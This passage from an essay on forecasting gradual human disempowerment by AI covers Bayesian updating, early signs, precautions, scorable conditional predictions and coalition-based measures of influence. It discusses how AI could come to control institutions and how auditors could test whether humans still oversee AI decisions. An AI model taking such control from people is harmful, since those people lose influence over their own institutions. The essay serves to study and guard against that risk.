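The result depends heavily on the 80% chance of visible loss. Ana and Ben, the two hypothetical forecasters who share a theory, gave loss only a 40% chance within ten years of the milestone. At 40%, belief falls to 21% even if everyone agrees that AI reached the milestone at the start of the decade. That is about the same as with an 80% chance of visible loss and complete uncertainty about the milestone. The size of the drop depends roughly on the chance that AI reached the milestone multiplied by the chance that loss would then have been visible. A proponent who expects slow or hidden losses should therefore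 lower their belief less after a decade without visible disempowerment, but should also have expected less visible damage from the start.

By contrast, the 2% rate of false alarms hardly affects how much a quiet decade should change belief in the threshold reading. If the rate were 20%, because the measures often counted losses that AI didn't cause, belief after a quiet decade past the milestone would be 10% instead of 8%. The rate matters far more when loss does appear. Visible loss after the milestone would raise belief from 30% to 94% with a 2% rate, but only to 63% with a 20% rate.

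If AI had an even chance of reaching the milestone, a decade without visible disempowerment lowers a proponent's estimate that it did from 50% to 43%, because they would consider disempowerment more likely if AI had reached it. This inference is reasonable, but a vague milestone makes it easy to overstate the drop and attribute the lack of disempowerment entirely to slow AI progress.

A second decade without visible disempowerment after the milestone would reduce belief from 8% to less than 2% if it were an independent test. But it wouldn't be fully independent, because whatever hid or delayed the losses in the first decade, such as poor measures or households living on savings, might do so again in the second.

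### What early signs can support

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, who had heard the confessions of many condemned witches, described how their accusers reasoned. If a woman had led an evil life, she was guilty. If she had led a good life, this also proved her guilt, because witches try to seem virtuous. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on probability, uses this case to explain why an observation and its opposite can't both support the same theory. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present belief:

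$$P(H) = P(H \mid E) \times P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E) \times P(\text{not } E)$$

For gradual disempowerment, this means that if calm before the milestone cannot count against the theory, trouble before the milestone cannot count for it either. In the calculation above, the chance of a visible loss before the milestone is 2% whether or not the threshold reading is true. Of 1,000 decades without the milestone, 20 show a loss, and the threshold reading is true in 6 of those 20, so belief in it stays at 30%.

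The two shifts don't have to be the same size. Someone who gives the theory a 30% chance might think trouble before the milestone has a 10% chance if the theory is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Trouble would then raise their belief to 68%, while calm would lower it only to 28%. Calm is about 22 times as likely as trouble, so it shifts their belief only about 1/22 as much. A proponent can consistently treat early trouble as strong evidence and early calm as weak evidence, but has to become slightly less confident after each calm decade.

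Proponents point to early signs. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, written by a co-author of the original paper, lists what it calls "obvious warning signs" from 2025. Albania appointed an AI system named Diella as a government minister, hoping it would gradually take over public procurement and reduce corruption. Some people held weddings with AI partners. The venture capital firm a16z and OpenAI were putting $100 million into political lobbying. The roundup also lists the fall in employment among young people in jobs that AI can automate.

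How much Diella should count depends on how surprising an AI minister would be if people were not losing their influence. A small country that wants to reduce corruption and attract attention might well appoint one anyway. Suppose someone with a 30% belief in the incremental reading thought an AI minister had a 60% chance of appearing somewhere in the world if the reading was true and a 50% chance if it was false. Diella would raise their belief to 34%, while the absence of any AI minister should have lowered it to 26%. Both changes are small, so anyone who would have given little weight to the absence of AI ministers should also give little weight to Diella.

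Lobbying is even weaker evidence. The roundup compares it to the methods of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily against its political opponents without replacing anyone's cognitive work. Rich industries tend to lobby whether or not the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is true, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The lobbying may still be a good reason to worry about AI regulation.

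Anyone who looks for warning signs will find some, since thousands of companies and governments are trying out AI at once. *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup #2* reports that at least six AI or AI-assisted artists entered the Billboard music charts in two months. It calls this a tipping point, although people still wrote the lyrics for all the major successes. The six artists would be better evidence if someone had predicted beforehand how many to expect if disempowerment were under way and if it were not.

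Interpreting observations after the fact causes a similar problem. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its author learned about gradual disempowerment on a course and then wondered whether patterns they had already seen at work were early, small-scale signs of it. They might be, but the observations came before the prediction, and a different theory might have seemed to explain different patterns.

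Early trouble may also have causes that predate AI. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society may have stopped organising itself around human flourishing long before AI, and looks for evidence in areas such as education and the media. If that is right, a decline in civic life after 2026 could be part of an existing trend. Measures that didn't separate this trend from the effects of AI would produce false alarms at a much higher rate than 2%, and visible loss would be weaker evidence for either reading.

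Clear losses before the milestone would count against the threshold reading, because the incremental reading predicts them much better. The calculations so far have compared one reading with its negation, under which losses were rare. To compare all the options, we can assign prior probabilities of 30% to the threshold reading, 30% to the incremental reading, and 40% to the view that no disempowerment is coming. As before, the chance of a decade without clear losses before the milestone is 98% under the threshold reading, 30% under the incremental reading, and 98% if no disempowerment is coming.

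| View | Belief at the start | After a quiet decade before the milestone | After visible loss before the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold reading | 30% | 38% | 3% |
| Incremental reading | 30% | 12% | 94% |
| No disempowerment | 40% | 51% | 4% |

After the quiet decade, a proponent can correctly say that the threshold reading has become more likely, even though gradual disempowerment as a whole has become less likely, as a critic would point out. The two readings together fall from 60% to just under 50%. Both changes happen because the incremental reading predicted the decade badly. After visible loss, gradual disempowerment looks very likely, but almost nobody should still believe that it waits for the milestone. A proponent who presents AI ministers and AI pop stars as real losses of influence therefore weakens the case for a capability-indexed prediction.

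Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, confused these two claims in 1942, with terrible consequences. He told a congressional hearing that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested that they were waiting for the right moment. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, another essay on probability, answers that a secret group might hold back, but the absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no such group. The calm could make patient saboteurs more likely relative to impatient ones, but it could not make saboteurs more likely overall. Similarly, the fact that nothing has happened yet is no reason to become more worried about gradual disempowerment.

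### Successful prevention can look like a false alarm

If governments take precautions against disempowerment and none is visible over the next decade, the precautions may have worked, or the threat may never have arisen. Similarly, a town that stays dry for ten years after building a flood wall may have been saved by the wall, or the river may never have risen. Jedlička discusses self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a rumour that a bank will fail, which makes customers withdraw their money until it does. A warning about disempowerment could instead prevent what it predicts.

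Belief in the theory then depends on how well we think the precautions worked. Assume that AI reaches the milestone early and that precautions prevent three quarters of the visible losses. The chance of visible loss if the threshold reading is true then drops from 80% to 20%, and a quiet decade lowers belief only from 30% to 26%. If the precautions did nothing, belief should fall to 8%. We can't tell which is right from a quiet decade in a single country, so it would be circular to argue that the precautions must have worked because nothing happened.

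It would help to compare countries that took precautions with countries that didn't, after AI had come to do most cognitive work in both. For example, some might require people to decide on criminal sentences, public spending and the use of police, while others leave these decisions to AI. There are several possible results:

- If only the countries without precautions lose human influence, this supports both the theory and the precautions.
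- If neither group loses influence, the theory becomes much less likely, and the precautions were probably unnecessary for this purpose.
- If both groups lose influence, the theory gains support but the precautions failed.
- If only the countries with precautions lose influence, they may have adopted them because they were already in trouble.

Real countries would not divide up this neatly. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, as Jedlička points out, but they also differ in wealth and in how they choose their governments. They also affect each other. A European rule could lead an American company to change its product everywhere, which would protect people in countries that took no precautions. Films and advice from AI could spread from those countries to ones that did take precautions.

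Competition between countries could also make ten years too short a test. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. A cautious country could look like a success in 2036 and lose its independence to a richer neighbour in 2050.

Norway shows how hard such comparisons are even with good data. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* discusses a controversial Norwegian book arguing that oil wealth has harmed the country. Oil money pays for about a quarter of government spending, and Norway has unusually high rates of sick leave and school dropout compared with neighbours that lack oil. These neighbours are a sensible comparison because they share much of Norway's history and many of its institutions. But sick leave doesn't measure political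 influence, and the roundup describes concrete lessons as hard to draw. Anyone comparing countries before and after AI would need to choose measures of influence in advance.

Comparing sectors within one country avoids some of these problems. A government might require human decisions in tax disputes but let AI handle disputes over building permits. Both groups of citizens would have the same constitution and the same income. If, after several years, people could still get an unfair tax bill changed but nobody could get a refused permit reconsidered, the requirement for human decisions would be a plausible reason. Introducing the requirement in randomly chosen regions first would be better still.

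Attempts to evade a precaution also help show whether it was needed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will try harder to get around a limit on AI when it sacrifices more value. If companies keep hiring people merely to sign whatever AI decides, the pressure to replace human judgment is probably real, and a rule that stops this practice is having an effect. If nobody tries to evade the rule, the pressure may be weak, or the penalties may be severe enough to deter everyone, so this evidence is most useful where penalties vary.

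### Acting on a low probability

A decade without visible disempowerment can make a theory much less likely and still leave good reasons to take precautions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment may weaken the ways people usually correct their mistakes, and could cause harms that are hard to recognise in advance. If proof would come only when people could no longer act on it, they have to decide whether to take precautions before they have it.

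Consider a country that values continued control over its institutions at $10 trillion. For $100 billion, it can keep enough trained officials, judges and engineers to run essential services without AI. If the threshold reading is true, the country will eventually lose control unless it does something, and this precaution has a 25% chance of preventing the loss. With an 8% belief in the threshold reading, the expected benefit is

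$$0.08 \times 0.25 \times \$10\text{ trillion} = \$200\text{ billion}$$

This is twice the cost, so the precaution is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 4%. The country should take it whether it believes the probability is 30% or 8%, so in this case the quiet decade does not change the decision.

A decade without visible disempowerment could change the decision about a more expensive precaution. Suppose a ban on more powerful AI would cost the country $2 trillion in lost benefits and have a 90% chance of preventing the loss. If the probability of the loss is 30%, the ban's expected benefit is $2.7 trillion and the ban is worthwhile. At 8%, the expected benefit is only $720 billion. The ban is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 22%, so even the fall to 21% after a decade with an unclear milestone would narrowly reverse the decision.

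If the decade was quiet because AI stalled, belief in the threshold reading remains at 30%, but the country might still postpone the ban because the danger is probably further away. Waiting adds little risk as long as the country can act before AI reaches the milestone. It is much riskier if AI could pass the milestone within a year or if negotiating a ban takes ten years.

These calculations don't make the theory more probable. At 8%, it is probably false, and the country keeps its trained staff for much the same reason that people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Proponents sometimes have an incentive to blur the difference between "this is likely" and "this is unlikely but would be terrible", because the first persuades voters more easily. Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating a low probability as a reason to do nothing.

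Such reasoning can justify too much. If someone values the loss at $10 quadrillion instead of $10 trillion, keeping the trained staff becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.004%, and a quiet decade would hardly ever lower their estimate that far. If the value is infinite, any precaution with some chance of working is worthwhile at any cost, and evidence stops mattering. People who think disempowerment would lead to extinction, as Krueger and Critch do, will reasonably put a very high value on avoiding it. But they need to be especially careful about the probabilities, since a small error in a tiny probability can decide whether a precaution seems worthwhile.

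The officials who interned Japanese Americans feared a grave attack, took no comfort from the lack of evidence, and imposed a certain and severe harm on innocent people. An expected-harm calculation that left out the harm to those people could have seemed to justify internment at almost any probability of attack. Precautions against AI can also harm people, for instance if a ban delays a medicine that AI would have helped to discover, or leaves a democracy weaker than a hostile state. The calculation should include these harms, including the chance that a precaution makes disempowerment more likely.

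The objection still leaves room for precautions, but it favours those that do little damage if the theory is false and are easy to reverse. Keeping trained judges is one example, since a country can stop doing it later. Giving the government permanent emergency powers over AI companies is much harder to undo, and could itself reduce people's influence. It also helps to state the probability at which a precaution stops being worthwhile, such as the 4% and 22% in the example, before the evidence comes in. A quiet decade after the milestone can then be reason enough to end a burdensome precaution, even if its supporters still find the danger frightening.

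## Writing capability-based predictions that can be scored

A prediction made in 2026 that people will lose control of the state once AI does most cognitive work could turn out to be right, but nobody could score it, because two people who agreed on every fact in 2045 might still disagree about whether AI did most of the work, whether people had lost control, and whether it was too early to tell. The forecaster can prevent most of these disputes by specifying in advance how to settle these questions.

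### The parts of a scorable prediction

The milestone needs a number, a measure and someone to take the measurement. "AI does at least half of a country's cognitive work, weighted by 2025 wages" has a number, but no statistical office publishes that figure yet. Until one does, a forecaster can name a panel of judges.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) took this approach in a survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, and participants estimated how likely a panel of experts was to pick each description as the best match for reality. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people, so one expensive demonstration would not be enough.

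A panel also needs a voting rule. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, experts estimated on average that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Aigazine reported this as 23% odds of rapid progress, and the institute itself initially presented it as a probability, then corrected the wording. The two are very different, because if exactly 23% of panelists are sure to choose the rapid scenario, the chance that a majority will choose it is zero.

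The forecaster then has to set a deadline for the outcome, counted from the milestone. Five years would be too short to test a theory of slow institutional decline, while most forecasters would not live to see the result after fifty. Ten or fifteen years is a reasonable compromise if proponents agree beforehand that their theory predicts visible effects by then.

Small details in an outcome's wording can decide whether a prediction is scored as correct. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already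 released both models. Someone asking whether governments would start to restrict powerful AI might have counted it.

The outcome also needs a comparison group, since a war or a financial crisis could take away voters' influence too. A forecaster who expects AI to cause the loss should therefore predict a larger loss in the countries or sectors that use AI most than in those that use it least.

The probability has to be a number, and readers need to know what the forecaster assumes about precautions. A 70% chance of loss should normally allow for the possibility that governments will act in time. A forecaster who means 70% *without* new precautions has to add their absence to the condition, and the prediction is then void if governments adopt any.

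A void date prevents a prediction from staying open forever. If the forecaster chooses 2060 and AI hasn't reached the milestone by then, the prediction ends without a score. The void date applies only to the milestone. If AI reaches the milestone in 2059 and the prediction allows ten years for the outcome, the prediction stays open until 2069.

Finally, the measure may not last as long as the prediction. Sarma and colleagues point out that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. A prediction about society might have to last thirty years. The forecaster should name a substitute in advance, or at least the people who will choose one, because anyone who picks a new measure in 2045 will already know which choice favours their side.

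### Measures of human influence

An outcome can be precise and still miss what people care about. One question on forecasting platforms, Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, has unusually exact criteria. It resolves as "yes" if credible sources report any one of several events, including these:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of a country's population from much of their money for a year.
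- AI systems prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months.

The question includes real figures that help forecasters judge how unusual such an event would be. For example, UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020 over possible financial crime, and about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction.

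A commenter objected that the criteria are far from what most people would call administrative disempowerment, which sounds more like AI taking over a government. The objection is fair, because a faulty fraud detector could freeze enough accounts to meet the first criterion in a country where voters still control the government, and officials could follow AI advice on every law without meeting any of the criteria. The forecasts also had too little participation to mean much. In early 2025 the question stood at 34% in a tiny Manifold market and at 7.9% on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, with 16 forecasters.

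Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that are closer to their theory. For the economy, they want to track not only labour's share of income but also how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how wealth is divided between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI, and changes in how culture passes between people. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces, how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do, and the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them.

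Most of these indicators measure how much people use AI, and heavy use is compatible with full human control. A company could let AI spend a billion dollars a year within limits that its directors set and could change tomorrow. Laws were also complicated before AI, and an AI system could explain a complicated law to voters who would never have read it. The effectiveness of democratic procedures is closest to the loss that the theory predicts, but it is also the hardest to measure.

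### Who can decide without whom

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) suggest a way to measure disempowerment in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by RAND. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

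A hypothetical hospital board has five members and decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The hospital replaces the human members with AI systems one at a time.

| People on the board | AI systems on the board | Minimal coalitions of people only | Minimal coalitions of AI only | Average number of people in a minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
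| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

The average in the last column falls by the same amount with every replacement, which fits the incremental reading. But after the third replacement, people can no longer decide anything without AI, and AI can decide without them, which looks more like a threshold. A forecaster therefore has to say which of these numbers the prediction is about.

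The people on the board could lose control even before the third replacement. With three people and two AI systems, the people can still win every vote if they stick together. But if the AI systems always vote the same way, they win every vote on which the people split. Two copies of the same model might well vote alike, so auditors should look at actual votes as well as the rules.

Replacing members combines two processes that Moon and Boudreaux distinguish. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. If two of the five people leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the minimal coalition shrinks from three people to two. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. If the hospital keeps all five people and adds two AI members, a majority needs four votes, and only five of the 35 minimal coalitions include no AI.

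They also describe agenda control, in which AI influences the options that reach human decision-makers. Suppose all five board members are human, but an AI system picks the three budgets they vote on from hundreds of possibilities. The votes produce the same ten human coalitions as before, but the board may never see the budget it would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is.

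A low override rate could mean that the AI gives excellent advice or that nobody checks it. Auditors could distinguish the two by planting a few clearly bad recommendations among the real ones. In a benefits office that normally overrides 2% of recommendations, the staff are probably still in charge if they catch 90% of the planted errors, but probably not if they catch 5%.

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one AI system that settles everything, but it could also be all five members of a human committee that must agree unanimously, so the number of coalitions alone doesn't prove that people have lost power. A prediction about human influence is therefore better scored on the coalition's members than on the number of coalitions. The main difficulty is identifying the coalitions. A hospital board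 has written voting rules, but nobody has a list of the coalitions that decide what an economy produces or which ideas spread.

### Scoring only when the milestone arrives

Let *A* be the event that AI reaches the milestone before the void date, and let *B* be the predicted loss of influence. In formal logic, "if *A*, then *B*" counts as true whenever *A* is false. Its probability is

$$P(\text{not } A \text{ or } B) = 1 - P(A) \times \big(1 - P(B \mid A)\big)$$

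If a proponent gives *A* a 10% chance and *B* a 70% chance given *A*, the logical statement "if *A*, then *B*" has a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 97%. For a sceptic who also gives *A* a 10% chance but thinks *B* would be impossible, the probability is still 90%. The two disagree sharply about what AI would do to society, yet both consider the statement very likely to be true, mainly because they see a 90% chance that AI never reaches the milestone.

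Scoring the conditional probability only when *A* occurs separates the two forecasts, because the proponent's is then 70% and the sceptic's is 0%. If *A* doesn't occur, neither is scored, just as people who bet on a tennis match usually get their money back if rain cancels it.

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the result *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

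$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. If *A* and *B* both occur, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If *A* occurs without *B*, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say so. If they say 90% to sound more convincing, they score 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, so their expected score worsens to 0.25.

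One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Separate predictions for many countries or sectors would provide better evidence. But the results wouldn't be fully independent, since the same AI systems and trade disputes affect them all.

Forecasters should also publish a separate probability for *A*. Suppose a proponent gives AI a 60% chance of reaching the milestone by 2040 and it doesn't. The prediction about society is void, but the forecast about AI gets a score of 0.36.

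### Results before the main milestone

If the milestone is decades away, a void rule is fair but delays the result for a long time. Using several milestones produces some results sooner. For example, a forecaster could make separate predictions for the five years after AI first does 25%, 50% and 75% of a country's cognitive work. The chances of visible loss in this table are invented and include a 2% chance of a false alarm if no disempowerment is coming.

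| View | After 25% substitution | After 50% substitution | After 75% substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental reading | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Threshold reading | 4% | 10% | 50% |
| No disempowerment | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If five quiet years follow the 25% milestone, the incremental reading gets a Brier score of 0.09, while the other two views score less than 0.002. That counts against the incremental reading but doesn't distinguish the threshold reading from the view that no disempowerment is coming. Five quiet years after the 75% milestone would distinguish them, because the threshold reading would score 0.25 and the no-disempowerment view 0.0004.

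The ladder works best if AI progresses slowly. If AI went from 25% to 75% in two years, the three periods would largely overlap, and one political crisis could decide all three predictions. In that case it would be fairer to treat them as one test.

Even the first milestone may be years away. Aigazine reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, up from 4.1%, and assisting workers is much less than substituting for them. Individual occupations will probably reach 25% sooner, so translators or claims handlers might provide the earliest results about bargaining power, though not about control of the state.

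A prediction about the order of events needs no date. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a well-known one in 2018 to clarify a dispute about whether AI would transform the economy gradually or abruptly. He predicted that world output would double in four years before it first doubled in one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so if he is right, people will see several years of extraordinary growth before output doubles in a single year. He would be wrong if output went straight from ordinary growth to doubling in a year, whether that happened in 2030 or 2090.

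Proponents of the threshold reading could similarly predict that AI will do half of a country's cognitive work before elections there lose much of their effect on government policy. They would have to define that effect, for instance as the share of winning parties' main promises that become law. The prediction can fail before AI reaches the milestone, for instance if elections lose much of their effect while AI does only 20% of the work and the comparison group shows no such decline. A sceptic, who expects no such loss, would also expect AI to reach 50% first, so the prediction distinguishes between the two readings of gradual disempowerment but does not test the sceptic's view.

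### Conditional questions for forecasters

Forecasting platforms and expert panels can collect conditional predictions from many people. A survey by Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, not because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Conditional predictions can separate these two sources of disagreement, which a question with only a date would mix.

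In that survey, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. If it happens, the median economist expects 55.0% of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 59.2% in the slow scenario and about 62% in early 2026. The economists' combined forecasts imply roughly a one-in-seven chance that the figure would fall below 45% in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues also checked each participant's answers for consistency. The probabilities of the three scenarios had to add up to 100%, and the overall forecast had to fit the conditional ones. For example, someone who expects 59% participation after slow progress and 55% after rapid progress can't expect 52% overall unless they expect less than 52% after moderate progress. Participants whose answers failed a check could revise them. This is an easy way to catch mistakes in forecasts that nobody can score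 until 2050.

One recent question about political influence is how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts this in May and June 2026, using the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which currently classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Overall, the median expert expects that number to stay about the same, but gives roughly a 25% chance that it will be at least four if AI progress is rapid.

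One advantage of the index is that an outside organisation already produces it. But a country could become authoritarian because a general seized power with ordinary soldiers, or keep a good rating for years while elected politicians passed whatever laws AI proposed. The forecast is therefore useful evidence about AI and democracy, but would be a poor substitute for one about gradual disempowerment.

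Other questions cover topics related to human influence but don't measure it. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists considered how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems, but a population could be good at solving problems and still have no say in which ones its government works on.

Questions with only a date remain common. The forecast for Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 30% before 2030?* (2024) was 1% in September 2025, with 32 forecasters. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* does include conditional questions, though, such as what would happen to jobs if AI stopped improving. Its typical question had 27 active forecasters in October 2026, which is enough to catch one person's mistake but not an error the whole group shares.

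To help choose good conditions, the Forecasting Research Institute has tested "conditional trees", diagrams in which experts link possible events and estimate how much each would change the chance of a later event. The administrative disempowerment question came from this work. Experts rated it one of the most informative questions about catastrophic risk from AI, which suggests that even a clumsy measure can be useful if specialists think its result would change their minds.

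### Conditional odds and causes

A forecast that loss of influence is more likely if AI reaches the milestone doesn't show that AI would cause the loss. Countries where AI does most cognitive work may differ in other ways from countries where it doesn't.

Imagine 1,000 possible futures for a country, half with strong courts and half with weak ones. Weak courts let companies automate more freely, so AI reaches the milestone in 60% of the futures with weak courts and 20% of those with strong courts. Weak courts also fail to protect voters, so people lose influence in 50% of the futures with weak courts and 10% of those with strong courts, whether or not AI reaches the milestone.

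| | Futures with the milestone | Loss of influence | Futures without the milestone | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong courts | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Weak courts | 300 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 400 | 160 (40%) | 600 | 140 (23%) |

AI has no effect on influence in this example, yet a forecaster who gives a 40% chance of loss with the milestone and 23% without it is exactly right and would score well. A government that banned AI because of this difference would not reduce the chance of loss. Comparing futures with equally strong courts shows that AI has no effect, because the chance of loss is then the same with and without the milestone.

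Karger and colleagues attribute the gap of 4.2 percentage points between the rapid and slow scenarios to AI, which gives their figure of about 10 million lost jobs. But they warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from slow ones in other ways too, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect. This matters even more for gradual disempowerment, which claims that AI *causes* humans to lose power. Without a comparison group, a high conditional probability would still be a forecast, but it would only weakly support the theory.

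### Conditional promises

Governments and companies can make conditional promises as well as conditional predictions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if its AI gains a dangerous ability, and to delay the system if they aren't ready. In one of his examples, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is making sure users can't easily get that guidance.

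Karnofsky argues that people can agree on a promise to respond to an AI ability even if they disagree about when it will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2080 gives up little by making the promise. The promise needs most of the same parts as a prediction, including a measurable trigger and someone independent to check it. However, it has to take effect early enough to leave time to act, whereas a prediction can be scored after the milestone is reached.

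For gradual disempowerment, the trigger could be AI doing a quarter of a government's casework, and the response could be to require a minimum number of people with the power to decide. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering such minimums for democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. On the hospital board, the minimum would have to be three people out of five. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations check whether they could still restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do the work. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete triggers for reviewing plans, such as AI automating more than 50% of AI research.

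### Three sample predictions

These predictions are illustrations, and their probabilities are invented. The first is about the economy.

> If the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports for two years in a row before the end of 2060 that AI does at least 75% of US cognitive work, weighted by 2025 wages, then ten years after the second report the Bureau of Economic Analysis will put labour's share of US GDP below 45%. The share will also have fallen by at least ten percentage points more than the average fall in the five high-income countries where AI does the least cognitive work. If either bureau doesn't publish its figure, nine economists appointed in 2027 will estimate it using the same definition. If AI hasn't reached 75% by the end of 2060, the prediction is void. The prediction's probability is 50%.

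Labour's share is about 60% today, so this would be a large fall. A proponent and a sceptic might still both accept the 50%, because the sceptic could expect people to live on dividends and keep their votes as wages matter less. This prediction therefore tests the economic part of the theory, not whether people who lose their wages also lose their influence.

A prediction about the state can test that more directly.

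> This prediction is void unless, before the end of 2060, AI does at least 75% of the cognitive work of central government in at least five member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, according to their national audit offices. Ten years after the fifth country reaches that level, independent auditors will rehearse twenty decisions in each of the first five, including the annual budget and the use of police. Elected politicians or judges will reverse each decision, and the auditors will check whether the government could carry out the reversal within thirty days. More than half of the reversals will fail in at least three of these five countries, but in at most one of the five OECD countries where AI does the least government work. If an audit office doesn't measure AI's share, a panel appointed in 2027 will do so, and the same panel will run the rehearsals if no auditors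 are available. A proponent of the threshold reading would give this prediction a probability of 60%, and a sceptic would give it 10%.

If the reversals fail as predicted, the proponent gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81. If people can still reverse the decisions, the scores are 0.36 and 0.01. The auditors should choose the reversals themselves, because politicians who rely on AI might rehearse only those the AI suggests. A pass would show only that people have kept the power to decide, because a government could pass the test and never reverse a decision in practice.

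The last example is about culture and uses an early milestone.

> If the UK's Office for National Statistics reports before the end of 2045 that AI does at least 25% of the country's cognitive work, weighted by 2025 wages, then five years later the media regulator Ofcom will follow two groups of 5,000 adults. The first group will want to spend less time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment, and the second will want to cut down on other online entertainment. After six months, more than half of the first group will have failed to cut their use by a quarter, and their failure rate will be at least 20 percentage points higher than the second group's. If either body doesn't provide the figures, a university chosen in 2027 will. If AI hasn't reached 25% by the end of 2045, the prediction is void. The probability is 45% on the incremental reading, 20% on the threshold reading and 15% for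 a sceptic.

There should be enough people to study, since Aigazine reports a forecast that 30% of adults will use AI companions by 2040. A comparison group is harder to find, because by the 2040s there may be little online entertainment made without any AI. Ofcom could run the comparison in 2027 and use that result if it can't find enough people later. Even then, the study would measure whether people control their own habits, which is only a small part of whether they still shape their culture.

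## When the capability condition shields the theory from testing

Suppose a proponent predicts in 2027 that people will lose control of the state within ten years of AI doing 75% of cognitive work. AI passes 75% in 2040, but in 2050 voters still remove governments, and governments still overrule their AI systems. The proponent answers that 75% was too low and that the danger starts at 95%. This could be an honest correction or an excuse. Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about how to tell the two apart.

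### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that nobody can test a scientific hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction from a theory, scientists also need auxiliary hypotheses, assumptions that connect the theory to something people can observe. An astronomer testing a theory of planetary motion, for example, has to assume that telescopes work in a certain way. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but Duhem wrote that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in Gershman, 2018, *How to never be wrong*).

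The theory behind gradual disempowerment is that institutions stop serving people once they no longer need them. To predict from this theory that people will lose influence by 2050, a forecaster also has to assume that AI will have replaced enough human work by then, that institutions change fast enough, that the chosen measures would detect a loss, and that nobody prevents it. If no loss has been measured by 2050, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is false.

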